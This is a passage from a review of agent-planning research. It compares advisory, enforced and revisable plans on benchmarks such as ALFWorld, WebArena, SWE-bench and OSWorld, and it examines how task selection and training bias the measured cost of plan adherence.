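- The **hierarchical** program divides the task into subgoals, gives them to separate workers and combines their output.
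- The **search** program has the model write up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and asks a model judge to pick the best run.

DeepSeek-V4 had these success rates:

| Set-up | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 5.8% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Advisory plan | 48.0% | 3.8% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed | 55.6% | 4.8% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
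| Sequential | 63.3% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 4.1% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | 91.8% | 5.7% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

An advisory plan raised success by at most 4 points and sometimes lowered it slightly. The main result is that success on ALFWorld rose from 48% with an advisory plan to 92% with an enforced one. But the 92% comes from the best of the four programs, which tried an average of 3.3 plans per task. The 44-point gain therefore includes the effect of searching over several plans and doesn't isolate the effect of enforcing one. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain, because three free-acting attempts with the same judge closed only part of the gap.

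The fixed program is much closer to an approved plan that the agent must follow. It scored 7.6 points higher than the advisory plan, about a sixth of the headline gain. The other 36 points came from revising plans, dividing tasks into subgoals or trying several plans.

Oota and colleagues also picked the best program for each benchmark after running all four. In a more realistic version, the model chose the kind of plan for each task and the matching program executed it. In that version, DeepSeek-V4 solved 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, 24 points more than with an advisory plan, and 46.0% of the WebArena tasks, about 1 point less.

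### The effect of a fixed plan changes with the benchmark

For all three models, this table shows the success rate with an advisory plan and then with the fixed program:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48.0% → 55.6% | 54.0% → 55.0% | 15.3% → 51.5% |
| Mind2Web | 3.8% → 4.8% | 3.6% → 3.6% | 4.3% → 14.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.0% → 37.2% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 12.6% → 24.7% |
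| WebArena | 47.2% → 37.2% | 33.8% → 36.4% | 30.4% → 29.0% |

The fixed program did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. For DeepSeek-V4, the apparent adherence cost was −7.6 points on ALFWorld, −1.2 on SWE-bench Verified and +10 on WebArena. The SWE-bench difference could easily be due to chance, because the fixed program's score had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The ALFWorld and WebArena differences are large compared with this kind of variation, and they have opposite signs.

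These figures only approximate the performance cost of adherence because the two arms didn't use the same plans. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged about six steps in both arms, but in the advisory arm the model first chose what kind of plan to write. It chose a sequential plan, which it expected to revise, on at least 107 of the 134 tasks, and almost never chose a fixed one. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of plan and how strictly it is enforced.

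Gemma's 36-point gain on ALFWorld is also suspect because its baseline was so low. In the ordinary ReAct loop, Gemma solved only 11.2% of the tasks without a plan and 15.3% with one, far below the other two models. The loop may not suit Gemma, in which case any program that replaced it might have raised the score, and much of the gain would come from the poor baseline.

### Telling an executor to follow a plan

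Most executors with an advisory plan didn't carry it out in full. Oota and colleagues summarise their results by saying that 22% to 45% of advisory runs kept the plan's structure on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified. Their detailed results give a wider range:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
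| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The summary leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's text also gives a range of 66% to 69% for WebArena, but the detailed results show 42% to 68%. All of these figures come from the strict checker that agreed only weakly with human annotators, so small differences between them mean little.

The fixed program did worse than advice in two cases, DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma on WebArena, which are also the two in which executors kept to the advisory plan most often. A possible explanation is that when an executor already follows most of its plan, enforcement can't increase adherence much but still prevents useful departures. However, both cases come from one benchmark, so the cause may instead be that websites are harder to plan for before the executor has seen the pages.

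Enforcement doesn't guarantee that the executor finishes the plan either. The fixed program completed every planned step in 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model, but in 3% to 9% of Mind2Web tasks and 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for both models that Oota and colleagues report. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 of its 4.8 planned steps yet solved about 37% of the issues, perhaps because it often found and fixed the bug during the first step or two.

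This undermines the SWE-bench comparison. About a quarter of DeepSeek-V4's advisory runs carried out the whole plan, by the checker's count. Only 1% of its enforced runs did, by a different measure, because Oota and colleagues didn't apply the checker to enforced runs. They reasoned that the program guarantees the order of the steps. It does, but an executor can stop after the first step without breaking that order. The near-equal success rates of 36.0% and 37.2% are therefore weak evidence about the effect of carrying out a plan.

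The researcher sets how strictly the plan binds, but a small step budget can keep the executor from adhering to it. That may have happened here, since a limit of 24 steps leaves little room to read code, write a test, patch and validate. Raising the limit might change the measured effect of enforcement, even with the same enforcement software.

### Repeating the plan

Reminders are the mildest way to increase adherence. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard four-phase plan in the context every five steps. This made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely but barely changed the other three models' adherence. Success improved for all four models, which would happen by chance about one time in 16 if reminders had no effect.

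Adherence rose for only one model, so higher adherence does not obviously explain the improvement in the other three. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop a model from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Much of this effect would not show up in the adherence score, which does not measure how much time the executor wastes within a phase. Alternatively, any reminder of the task might help. Researchers could test this by repeating the bug report, instead of the plan, every five steps.

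The same interval also gives different models very different numbers of reminders. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small's runs contained about 179 transitions from one action to the next, and DeepSeek-V3's contained 27. If each transition is roughly one step, Devstral-small would receive the plan about 35 times and DeepSeek-V3 about five.

### Revising the plan only when something fails

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested revising a plan only when a call fails, using questions that the model must answer by looking up data. In one arm, the model wrote a complete sequence of tool calls, and software executed them without consulting the model again unless a call failed. After a failure, the model saw the results so far and rewrote the rest of the plan. In the other arm, the model chose one call at a time and saw each result before choosing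 the next. Both arms had the same tools and worked examples, and a limit of 30 calls.

Otani and colleagues tested four models on about 3,000 questions from five datasets, running each configuration three times. The two arms' accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points in 15 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. They found no consistent advantage for step-by-step planning, which used two to three times as many tokens in most settings.

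The agent with a full plan saves tokens by reading less. A step-by-step agent has to reread the tool descriptions and history before every call, although it usually wrote fewer tokens. Only GPT-5-mini wrote more when it planned step by step.

There were large exceptions in both directions. With the full plan, Gemini-3-Flash was 15 and 17 points more accurate on the GrailQA and GraphQ datasets, respectively, while Qwen3-235B was 10 points less accurate on questions that required combining several Wikipedia searches.

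Gemini's result probably comes more from a fault in the step-by-step arm than from the plan. In that arm, Gemini often repeated a failed call with identical arguments. It repeated at least one call on 29% of GrailQA questions and 36% of GraphQ questions, compared with 2% and 0% when it had a full plan. Software that blocked identical calls might remove much of the full plan's 17-point gain, so an experiment without that control could overstate the plan's effect.

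Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks. A failed database lookup returns no valid result, which is a clear signal to revise the plan. Other tasks have less obvious failures. For example, a household robot can open a fridge without error and find that the apple it needs isn't there.

Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, tested a more sensitive trigger. Their executor writes up to five actions at once and predicts what each will do. Software compares each result with the prediction, and if they don't match, it discards the remaining actions and has the executor write new ones. Actions that only gather information need no prediction, but after one of them the executor has to reconsider any later action that does more than gather information.

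The tests used ALFWorld, a text game about school science called ScienceWorld, and EB-Habitat, in which the executor does household tasks from images. These are the average scores out of 100 over two or three models:

| Set-up | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.8 | 89.4 | 66.9 |
| Up to five actions, unchecked | 83.6 | 82.6 | 56.6 |
| Up to five actions, revised on a mismatch | 88.6 | 88.9 | 67.8 |

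Committing to even five actions without checking lowered the score by 5 to 10 points. In one unchecked run, the executor tried to put a cup into a closed oven, failed, and turned the oven on anyway. Revising the plan when there was a mismatch recovered almost all of the loss and used about 30% fewer tokens, weighted by price, than choosing one action at a time.

Zhu and colleagues also tried revising the plan only when the environment reported a failure, as Otani and colleagues did. Compared with revising after a mismatch, this scored 3.7 points lower on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each. The ALFWorld difference is only five of 134 tasks, so it could be chance. Both results fit the idea that error messages miss some of the moments when a plan stops working.

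A batch of five actions is much shorter than a plan for a whole task, and nobody approved it in advance. The experiment is still useful because it changes what triggers a revision while keeping most of the system the same. It also shows that the same rule can be more or less strict in different settings. About 67% of the checked results matched their predictions in the text games, compared with 29% in the image-based tasks, so the rule interrupted the executor after about a third of checked actions in the games and more than two-thirds in the image-based tasks.

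### How often to replan

More frequent revision gives the executor newer information, but also more opportunities to abandon a good plan. Oota and colleagues' fixed and sequential programs allow a rough test of revision, because both enforce the current plan but only the sequential one revises it. Success was higher with revision in seven of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, and lower in five. The differences ranged from a gain of 11 points for Qwen3.6 on ALFWorld to a loss of 8 points for Gemma on SWE-bench Verified.

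Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, varied the interval more finely. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 100 games of Crafter at each of several planning frequencies, with no extra training:

| Planning frequency | Score | Tokens written per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 34.3% | 560 |
| Every four steps | 37.9% | 11,511 |
| Every step | 34.9% | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps, a middle frequency, scored highest. Planning at every step scored lower and used more than three times as many tokens. If the score is the share of Crafter's 22 achievements that the player unlocks, planning every four steps gained about 0.8 of an achievement over never planning. That estimate may be slightly too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky.

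Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent replanning makes behaviour unstable, and they tested this in a game where the player must find a route through a network while seeing only part of it. Agents that planned at every step returned to the place they had just left more often than any others. Agents with no plan also did so often, while those that planned at moderate intervals moved more consistently.

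"Never" in this experiment means that the agent had no plan, so the first row does not show how an agent performs with a plan it never revises. The plans were also advisory. Between planning steps, the model was prompted to look at its previous plan and choose an action, but no software checked that the action matched the plan. The results therefore concern how often to update an advisory plan.

The best planning frequency also depended on the model and the game. Llama-3.1-8B's performance in Crafter fell sharply as it planned more often. In the route-finding game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or with one every 16 steps, which in practice usually meant a single plan at the start. In Crafter it did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for reasoning. Like DeepSeek-R1's malformed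 tool calls, this is a formatting fault that a researcher could mistake for an effect of planning.

### Reporting a curve

A single figure for the adherence cost can mislead even when the measurement is sound. For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the apparent cost relative to advice is −8 points with no revision and −15 with revision after each result. On WebArena, the corresponding costs are 10 and 8 points. Someone who measured only one of these four cases couldn't predict the other three.

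A better report would give the success rate at each level of strictness. In an invented example, a coding agent gets the same saved plan for each bug at every level:

| Level | Success | Original steps carried out | Points lost relative to showing the plan once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan shown once | 60% | 45% | 0 |
| Plan repeated | 62% | 60% | −2 |
| Revision on failure | 61% | 80% | −1 |
| Revision every ten steps | 57% | 84% | 3 |
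| No revision | 52% | 96% | 8 |

The full table shows that an agent allowed to revise the plan on failure carries out 80% of the approved steps with no loss of success. A team that tested only the strictest level would miss this better option and conclude that adherence lowers success by 8 points. A team that needs nearly every step, perhaps because each one is a safety check, can see that the last 16 points of adherence lower success by 9 points.

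The column for steps carried out is as important as the success rate. If it barely changes between two levels of strictness, the stricter setting didn't make the executor follow the plan more closely, and any change in success has another cause.

The levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the slope of a line through them has no meaning. A researcher can instead plot success against the measured share of steps carried out, but should still draw conclusions by comparing the assigned levels. Executors may follow the plan more closely on easy tasks, which would distort the curve just as it distorts logs.

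The researcher should also report how often the executor revised the plan and how many runs reached the step or token limit. If many runs reached the limit, as probably happened with the fixed program on SWE-bench Verified, the curve should include results at a second, larger budget. A team that uses the curve to pick the best level should measure that level again on new tasks, because the highest point on a noisy curve is usually somewhat too high.

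## Results from selected tasks

The measured performance loss from following a plan also depends on which tasks the researchers count. If they keep only tasks that an agent has already solved without having to follow a plan, a system that must follow one can do worse than that agent but never better. If they keep only tasks that someone solved with a plan, the plan will look better than it is.

### An agent that plans before it sees the screen

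In *Camels Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on a real desktop. In the free-acting version, one model looks at a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and looks again. In the plan-bound version, a planner that never sees the screen writes a complete program in advance. A second model looks at the screen, but only to answer questions written into the program, such as whether a cookie banner is visible or where a button is. Software uses the answers to choose among branches the planner has already written.

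Because the planner has to guess what might be on the screen, the programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of the planned steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. Nothing can revise the plan, but the branches provide some of the flexibility that revision would.

According to the abstract, the method keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves the performance of smaller open models by up to 19%.

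The 57% is 62 of 109 tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen. According to an appendix, these are the tasks Claude had solved when acting freely, in one attempt of at most 15 steps. Tasks for two smaller open models were selected in the same way, giving 76 for OpenCUA-32B and 60 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The free agents' overall scores are consistent with this selection. OSWorld has 369 tasks, including 30 that software can't score and that count as solved by default. Adding 30 to each set and dividing by 369 gives the overall scores of 37.7%, 28.7% and 24.4%.

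| Tasks | Free agent, one attempt | Plan-bound, one attempt | Plan-bound, three attempts | Plan-bound, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's 109 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 57 (52%) | 62 (57%) |
| OpenCUA's 76 | 76 | 22 (29%) | 37 (49%) | 48 (63%) |
| UI-TARS's 60 | 60 | 25 (42%) | 35 (58%) | 39 (65%) |
| All 339 that software can score, UI-TARS | 60 | 51 (15%) | 77 (23%) | Not reported |

In the first three rows, the free agent scores 100% because the set contains only tasks it solved. It had one attempt at each, while the plan-bound system solved 57% of them in at least one of five attempts. For Claude, the plan-bound system's score is 28% when both systems get one attempt, and almost 73% when the plan-bound system gets 20.

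The 19% gain comes from UI-TARS on all 369 tasks. The plan-bound system solved 107 tasks within three attempts, while the free agent solved 90 in one, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. With one attempt each, the plan-bound system did worse, solving 51 of the 339 scorable tasks compared with the free agent's 60. The planner was also apparently GPT-5, a much stronger model than UI-TARS, so even a real gain wouldn't show that planning in advance helps.

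### Counting losses but not gains

In the two UI-TARS rows, the plan-bound system solved only 58% of the 60 tasks that the free agent had solved, within three attempts, but it solved 28% more tasks than the free agent overall. The 60 tasks exclude every task that only the plan-bound system could solve.

If both rows come from the same runs, as they seem to, the table also shows how many tasks only one of the two systems solved. With one attempt, only the free agent solved 35 tasks, and only the plan-bound system solved another 26. With three attempts, those counts were 25 and 42.

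For Claude, Foerster and colleagues report only the plan-bound system's losses, not how it did on the other 230 scorable tasks. To match free Claude's total of 109, it would have to solve 47 of those tasks, or 20%, within five attempts. The plan-bound UI-TARS system solved 15% of the tasks that its free counterpart had failed, within three attempts. With five attempts, the plan-bound Claude system may therefore reach much more than 57% of free Claude's total. The 28% figure for one attempt is probably also too low, though the true figure is uncertain.

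The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between models. On UI-TARS's 60 tasks, the plan-bound system solved between 65% and 68% within five attempts, whichever of the three models read the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the planner. But the weakest of the three models could solve these tasks alone, which left little room for a stronger model to do better.

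Task selection causes less bias when researchers compare two plan-bound systems. On the same 60 tasks, the full planner solved 35 within three attempts, while a version without detailed instructions solved 11. The tasks were chosen based on the free agent's past success, which gave neither version of the planner an obvious advantage.

### How a lucky success distorts the comparison

Selecting on a past success creates a gap even between two equally good systems. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. It solves 45 easy tasks and 15 hard ones on average, and a researcher keeps those 60. A second system with exactly the same chances then attempts them:

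one attempt: (45 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.3) ÷ 60 = 75%

five attempts: (45 × (1 − 0.1⁵) + 15 × (1 − 0.7⁵)) ÷ 60 ≈ 96%

The second system appears to lose 25 points with one attempt and 4 points with five, although it is as good as the first. The first system solved some of the 60 selected tasks by luck, and the second doesn't have the same luck on those tasks. It makes up for this on the 40 discarded tasks, where it solves 15 on average, so both systems solve 60 of the 100 tasks.

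In general, if the chance of success has mean m and variance v across tasks, an equally good system solves a share m + v/m of the kept tasks in one attempt. Here m is 0.6 and v is 0.09, which again gives 0.75. If every task had the same 60% chance, the kept tasks would be no easier than the rest, and the second system would solve 60% of them.

The repeated runs by Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how consistently real agents solve the same issues. Across three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini solved 96 of 497 issues in some runs but not all. If the runs differed only by chance, about 32 of the roughly 280 issues solved in one run would go unsolved in the next, so a second run under the same conditions would solve about 89% of the issues the first one solved. The same calculation gives 80% for Devstral-small, 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and 64% for DeepSeek-R1.

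Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Claude on OSWorld. If the free agent would solve 75% of the 109 tasks on a second attempt, then the plan-bound system's 28% on one attempt should be compared with 75% rather than 100%. Running the free agent again on the 109 tasks would measure this figure.

Overall scores vary less than individual task results because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. In a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), the score from a single run on SWE-bench Verified still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of ten identical runs they used. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points took about nine runs.

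### Choosing tasks on one set of runs and scoring on another

A researcher who wants a smaller set of tasks can select it using some runs and score it on others. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), a study of how agents recover from failures, selects tasks using four repeats and measures success on four more. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) selects tasks using past runs and tests the selection only on later ones.

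Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the chosen tasks can still favor the system used to select them. Suppose a free agent solves 90% of type A tasks and 30% of type B tasks, while a plan-bound agent solves 30% of type A and 90% of type B. With equal numbers of each type, both solve 60% overall. If the researcher keeps only the tasks that the free agent solved in a single initial run, three-quarters of them will be type A. On fresh runs of those tasks, the free agent will solve 75% and the plan-bound agent 45%, a 30-point gap that doesn't exist on the full set.

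A set of tasks that the free agent *failed* has the reverse problem. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an equally good second system solves 15 of the 40 discarded tasks, or 38%, compared with the free agent's zero. A plan with no effect could therefore seem to help on those tasks. The safest choices are to run every task or to select tasks by a criterion that doesn't depend on any agent's results, such as the application each task uses.

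### What happens on the full set

In a follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems. They ran 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that also provides tools, and gave free and plan-bound agents five attempts each. When Claude Sonnet 5 did both the planning and the screen reading, it solved 38.8%, compared with 51.0% when it acted freely. Kimi K2.5 solved 25.5% with a plan and 42.1% without.

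The plan-bound systems achieved 76% and 61% of the free agents' performance by the measure in the earlier abstract. These are much better comparisons than the 57%, but they still show a raw gap rather than the cost of adherence, because the free agents had no plan. The software also restricted which websites the plan-bound agent could contact, which may have blocked some successful routes.

UI-TARS again seemed to benefit, scoring 23.5% alone and 36.8% when GPT-5 planned for it. The gain likely came from the stronger planner, since plans lowered success for both models that wrote their own.

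The overall gap hides large differences between applications. This table separates the three applications in which Sonnet solved more tasks with a plan, and the three groups with the largest losses:

| Applications | Tasks | Sonnet, free | Sonnet, plan-bound | Kimi, free | Kimi, plan-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP, VLC, VS Code | 66 | 41% | 61% | 44% | 48% |
| Calc, Impress, several applications at once | 187 | 51% | 26% | 36% | 15% |
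| Chrome, Writer, Thunderbird, operating system | 108 | 56% | 48% | 51% | 30% |

Planning in advance would appear to raise Sonnet's success rate by 20 points in a study of only the first group of applications, and to halve it in a study of only the second. Sorting applications by their results exaggerates such differences, for the same reason that keeping solved tasks does. But the sorting did not use Kimi's results, which follow a similar pattern, so at least some of the difference is probably real.

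Scoring may explain part of the reversal. In the original OSWorld, these three applications contain 18 of the 30 tasks that software can't score, including 10 in GIMP. Free Sonnet solved 9 of the 26 GIMP tasks, so if the tasks are the same, it can't have received credit for all 10 by default. If the plan-bound system did receive that credit, some of its lead came from the scoring.

### Tasks that favour the plan

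Liu and colleagues made the opposite selection when they extended their study to SWE-bench Pro. Their models solved almost none of the benchmark's 266 Python tasks. To get a more useful comparison, the researchers kept the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

If a researcher reused those successful runs to compare plans, the standard plan would have an unfair advantage, and an equally good alternative would look worse. All 31 tasks were solved at least once with the standard plan, and a task that can be solved only without a plan could not have entered the set.

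The main finding from these tasks is that average adherence was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified. This finding is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't compare success rates. The difference may be an underestimate, though, because the other 235 tasks are presumably harder, and a run that gets stuck early can't complete the plan.

For SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues checked their results on another subset, the issues that a model had solved in all or none of three runs with the standard plan. This left 287 to 401 issues per model. The check sensibly tests whether a result depends on unstable tasks, but it also removes many of the tasks on which a different plan is most likely to matter. If a model has an 80% or 20% chance of solving an issue, small changes are likely to help or hurt it, and about half of such issues drop out.

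Liu and colleagues' lists of issues that models solved only without a plan are not evidence that removing the plan helped, because selecting issues this way easily produces false discoveries. Repeated runs shortened the lists by about two-thirds overall. For GPT-5 mini, two runs with the same setup would each solve about 32 issues that the other missed, nearly the same as the 34 it solved only without a plan. For the other three models, chance alone would produce even longer lists than the original ones.

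### Memorised tasks

Selecting solved tasks also tends to select memorised ones. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 bugs, a model has memorised the fixes for 20. Without an enforced plan, it solves 95% of those and 50% of the rest. An enforced plan makes it reproduce even the bugs whose fixes it has memorised, and its success rate falls to 75% on those bugs but only to 48% on the others.

| Tasks | Share remembered | Free | Enforced | Points lost |
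|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bugs only | 0% | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Whole benchmark | 20% | 59% | 53% | 6 |
| Bugs the free agent solved once, run again | 32% | 64% | 57% | 8 |

For a team whose code the model has never seen, the relevant loss is the one on new bugs, which is 2 points. The loss on the benchmark is almost three times as large, and selecting tasks the model has solved before raises it further, even when the loss is measured on fresh runs.

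Selecting only the 31 tasks that some model solved weakens SWE-bench Pro's main advantage. SWE-bench Pro uses projects with certain software licences to try to keep its code out of training data. But if a few fixes leaked anyway, the tasks they solve are more likely than others to be among the 31.

Contamination can also lead to underestimates of how much plan adherence reduces performance. Liu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models on successful runs from SWE-bench Verified, in which case a model may have learned the standard workflow along with the fixes. The measured drop in performance from following that workflow would then be a poor guide to the drop from following an engineer's unfamiliar plan.

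Researchers can also overfit to a benchmark. Foerster and colleagues developed their planner's instructions by studying successful plans on OSWorld and added advice about recurring problems such as cookie banners. Those instructions account for much of the rise from 11 to 35 solved tasks. Some of the advice should help on any desktop, but nobody has tested how much of the gain would carry over to tasks the researchers hadn't seen.

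### Length and predictability

A plan written in advance is more likely to fail on a long task, because each extra step is another chance for something unexpected to happen. If each step has a 97% chance of going as planned, a 5-step plan runs without a surprise 86% of the time and a 30-step plan 40% of the time.

The 109 Claude tasks are short in this sense because the free agent had to finish each one within 15 steps. With 50 steps, the same model's published score is 58.1%, or about 214 tasks, compared with 139 here. The selected set therefore leaves out most of the tasks that Claude can do only with more steps, and planning in advance may reduce performance most on those tasks.

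A task's predictability probably matters more than its length. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark of office and banking tasks, require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. An agent that failed all six because it couldn't replan would lose only about 6 percentage points.

The 60 new tasks all require the agent to change its plan partway through. For example, the agent may reach a checkout page and learn that it has to log in first. CaMeL, the fixed-plan system that Foerster and colleagues adapted, performs well on AgentDojo but solved none of the new tasks with any of the four main models. The same models solved 10% to 60% of the tasks when acting freely. DRIFT, which writes a plan first but can revise it, solved 12% to 37%.

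A fixed plan is almost certain to fail completely when the researchers choose tasks it can't handle. The new tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps instead of 3.5, and involve more tools and applications, so comparing the two benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. AgentDojo probably understates how much a fixed plan reduces performance, though, and the new benchmark overstates it.

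Whether a task is predictable also depends on the interface. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) judged that an agent could do every WebArena task with a program written in advance, and 81% of the tasks without calling a language model while the program runs. They analyzed the tasks rather than measuring success rates, and they assumed that websites offer named operations such as "post a comment". An agent that has to click through pages can't know in advance where the buttons will be, so their analysis is compatible with the 10 points that DeepSeek-V4 lost under a fixed plan on WebArena.

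A team can apply a published result to its own work if the researchers label each task as predictable or not before running anything, and report the performance loss for each group. For example, if enforcing the plan lowers scores by 2 points on predictable tasks and 40 on the others, a team whose tasks are 90% predictable should expect to lose about 6 points, and a team with an even mix about 21.

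## Experiments that train the executor to follow plans

An executor's success under a plan also depends on what it was trained to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a reward. This usually trains agents to pick one action at a time, so producing a plan as well may be unfamiliar to them. If so, some of the measured loss comes from lack of practice, and more training could remove it.

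### One plan format before and after training

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two formats on ALFWorld's household tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The step-by-step format is an ordinary ReAct loop. In the plan format, the model writes a short subgoal, such as finding and cooling a cup, and marks at each step whether it is keeping or switching the subgoal before it acts.

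They first ran the untrained model in both formats. Then they trained separate copies in each format with several methods, including these three:

- **PPO** uses a second model to predict how well a run will go, and reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted.
- **GRPO** compares several runs on the same task and reinforces the better ones.
- **GiGPO** does the same, but also compares the actions that different runs took in the same situation.

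| Training | Step by step | With subgoals | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% | −5.4 |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% | +13.1 |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% | −1.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% | +4.4 |

Someone who tested only the untrained model would conclude that planning reduces its successes by almost two-thirds, but after PPO training, the same format clearly improves performance.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the untrained model wasn't good enough at following instructions. The plan format requires three labelled blocks in a fixed order and omits the reasoning block used in the step-by-step version. The early loss could therefore come from malformed replies or missing reasoning rather than from planning. Counting the malformed replies would help distinguish these causes.

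Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gain with PPO is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gain with GiGPO is only about twice its standard error, and its step-by-step figure comes from the paper that introduced the method, not from a new run. The small loss with GRPO is well within the noise. The evidence that training turns a loss into a gain is therefore good only for PPO.

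The subgoals are also only advisory, because the instructions tell the model to reconsider them at every step.

### Larger models had less to learn

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no initial loss in performance in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In its set-up, a model lists the steps for the whole task and revises the remaining steps after every action. The experiments used six text-based tasks, including ALFWorld, and a model judge scored each run on whether it completed the task and how efficiently.

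This table puts their results next to the PPO result. A positive number means that the model did better with a plan.

| Model | Gain from the plan before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Peng and colleagues) | −5.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Lu and colleagues) | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Lu and colleagues) | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (Lu and colleagues) | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Training barely changed the average gain for the three larger models, which was 5.6 points before and 4.9 after. On two games that Lu and colleagues left out of the training data, the trained models still gained about 5 points on average. A likely explanation is that the larger models could already use a plan, while the smallest one first had to learn the format. But the two studies also use different plan formats and scoring, so model size may not be the reason.

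The after-training gains are also confounded by a difference in rewards. The models with plans earned extra rewards for writing good plans and following them, while the models without plans earned rewards only for results and correct formatting. Some of the 4.9 points may come from the extra rewards.

### Training on the same actions, with and without plans

Paglieri and colleagues came closer to giving the models with and without plans the same training. They had Llama-3.3-70B play 1,024 games of Crafter, writing a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the plans and actions, and another to imitate the same actions with the plans deleted. They trained both copies further with PPO and, for comparison, trained two more copies with PPO alone.

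| Training | Never plans | Plans when it chooses to | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 27.4% | 21.0% | −6.4 |
| Imitation only | 28.6% | 34.3% | +5.7 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 29.8% | 38.7% | +8.9 |

In this game, planning still hurt performance when the model was trained with PPO alone. The model needed examples of good planning first. Peng and colleagues' model needed no such examples, perhaps because a short subgoal is easier to learn than a free-form plan. Two teams could therefore both train their agents with plans, and one could report that planning helps while the other reports that it hurts.

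Matching the actions didn't make the training completely equal. The larger model's plans explain why it acted as it did, so the copy that learned from them had more information about the game. It also wrote about twice as many tokens per game as the copy that never planned (1,714 versus 878). As with the oracle plan, giving the other copy the same information in the form of notes would show how much of the 8.9 points comes from the habit of planning.

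### Following someone else's plan

In all these comparisons, the executor follows plans it wrote itself. Following a plan from a person or another model may take a different skill.

Paglieri and colleagues also had a person write plans for their trained agent. In one game, the agent followed a series of four plans to find iron, set up a crafting table and furnace, make a pickaxe and collect a diamond, which completes Crafter. None of the agents did this on their own. In another game, the agent followed a plan to shelter in a cave and seal itself in with a stone block, which it had never done during training.

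Only the agent with both imitation and PPO training could use human plans this well. The original model and the imitation-only model strayed from the plans more often and made more mistakes in combat. This suggests that testing human oversight with an untrained executor could make human plans look less useful than they would be with a trained one.

The evidence, though, is a set of examples without success rates. Getting the diamond took about 20 attempts, and the person could base each new plan on the game so far. Much of the improvement probably came from the person's knowledge of Crafter. A stronger test would give the model the same human plans at each stage of training and count how many it completed.

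*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test with agents that operate a phone. The plan here is only the next action, which the model writes in its reasoning before it acts. Sometimes the model then takes a different action, such as launching an app after writing that it will tap a plus button.

Cai and colleagues compared two models trained from the same starting point on the same 10,000 examples. The baseline learned from rewards for correct actions. The second model's training also taught it to carry out a correct step once it had stated one. The researchers then took 23 screens on which the baseline had stated a valid step but done something else, gave both models the baseline's exact reasoning, and let each produce the action. The baseline got 13 of the 23 right, and the second model got all 23.

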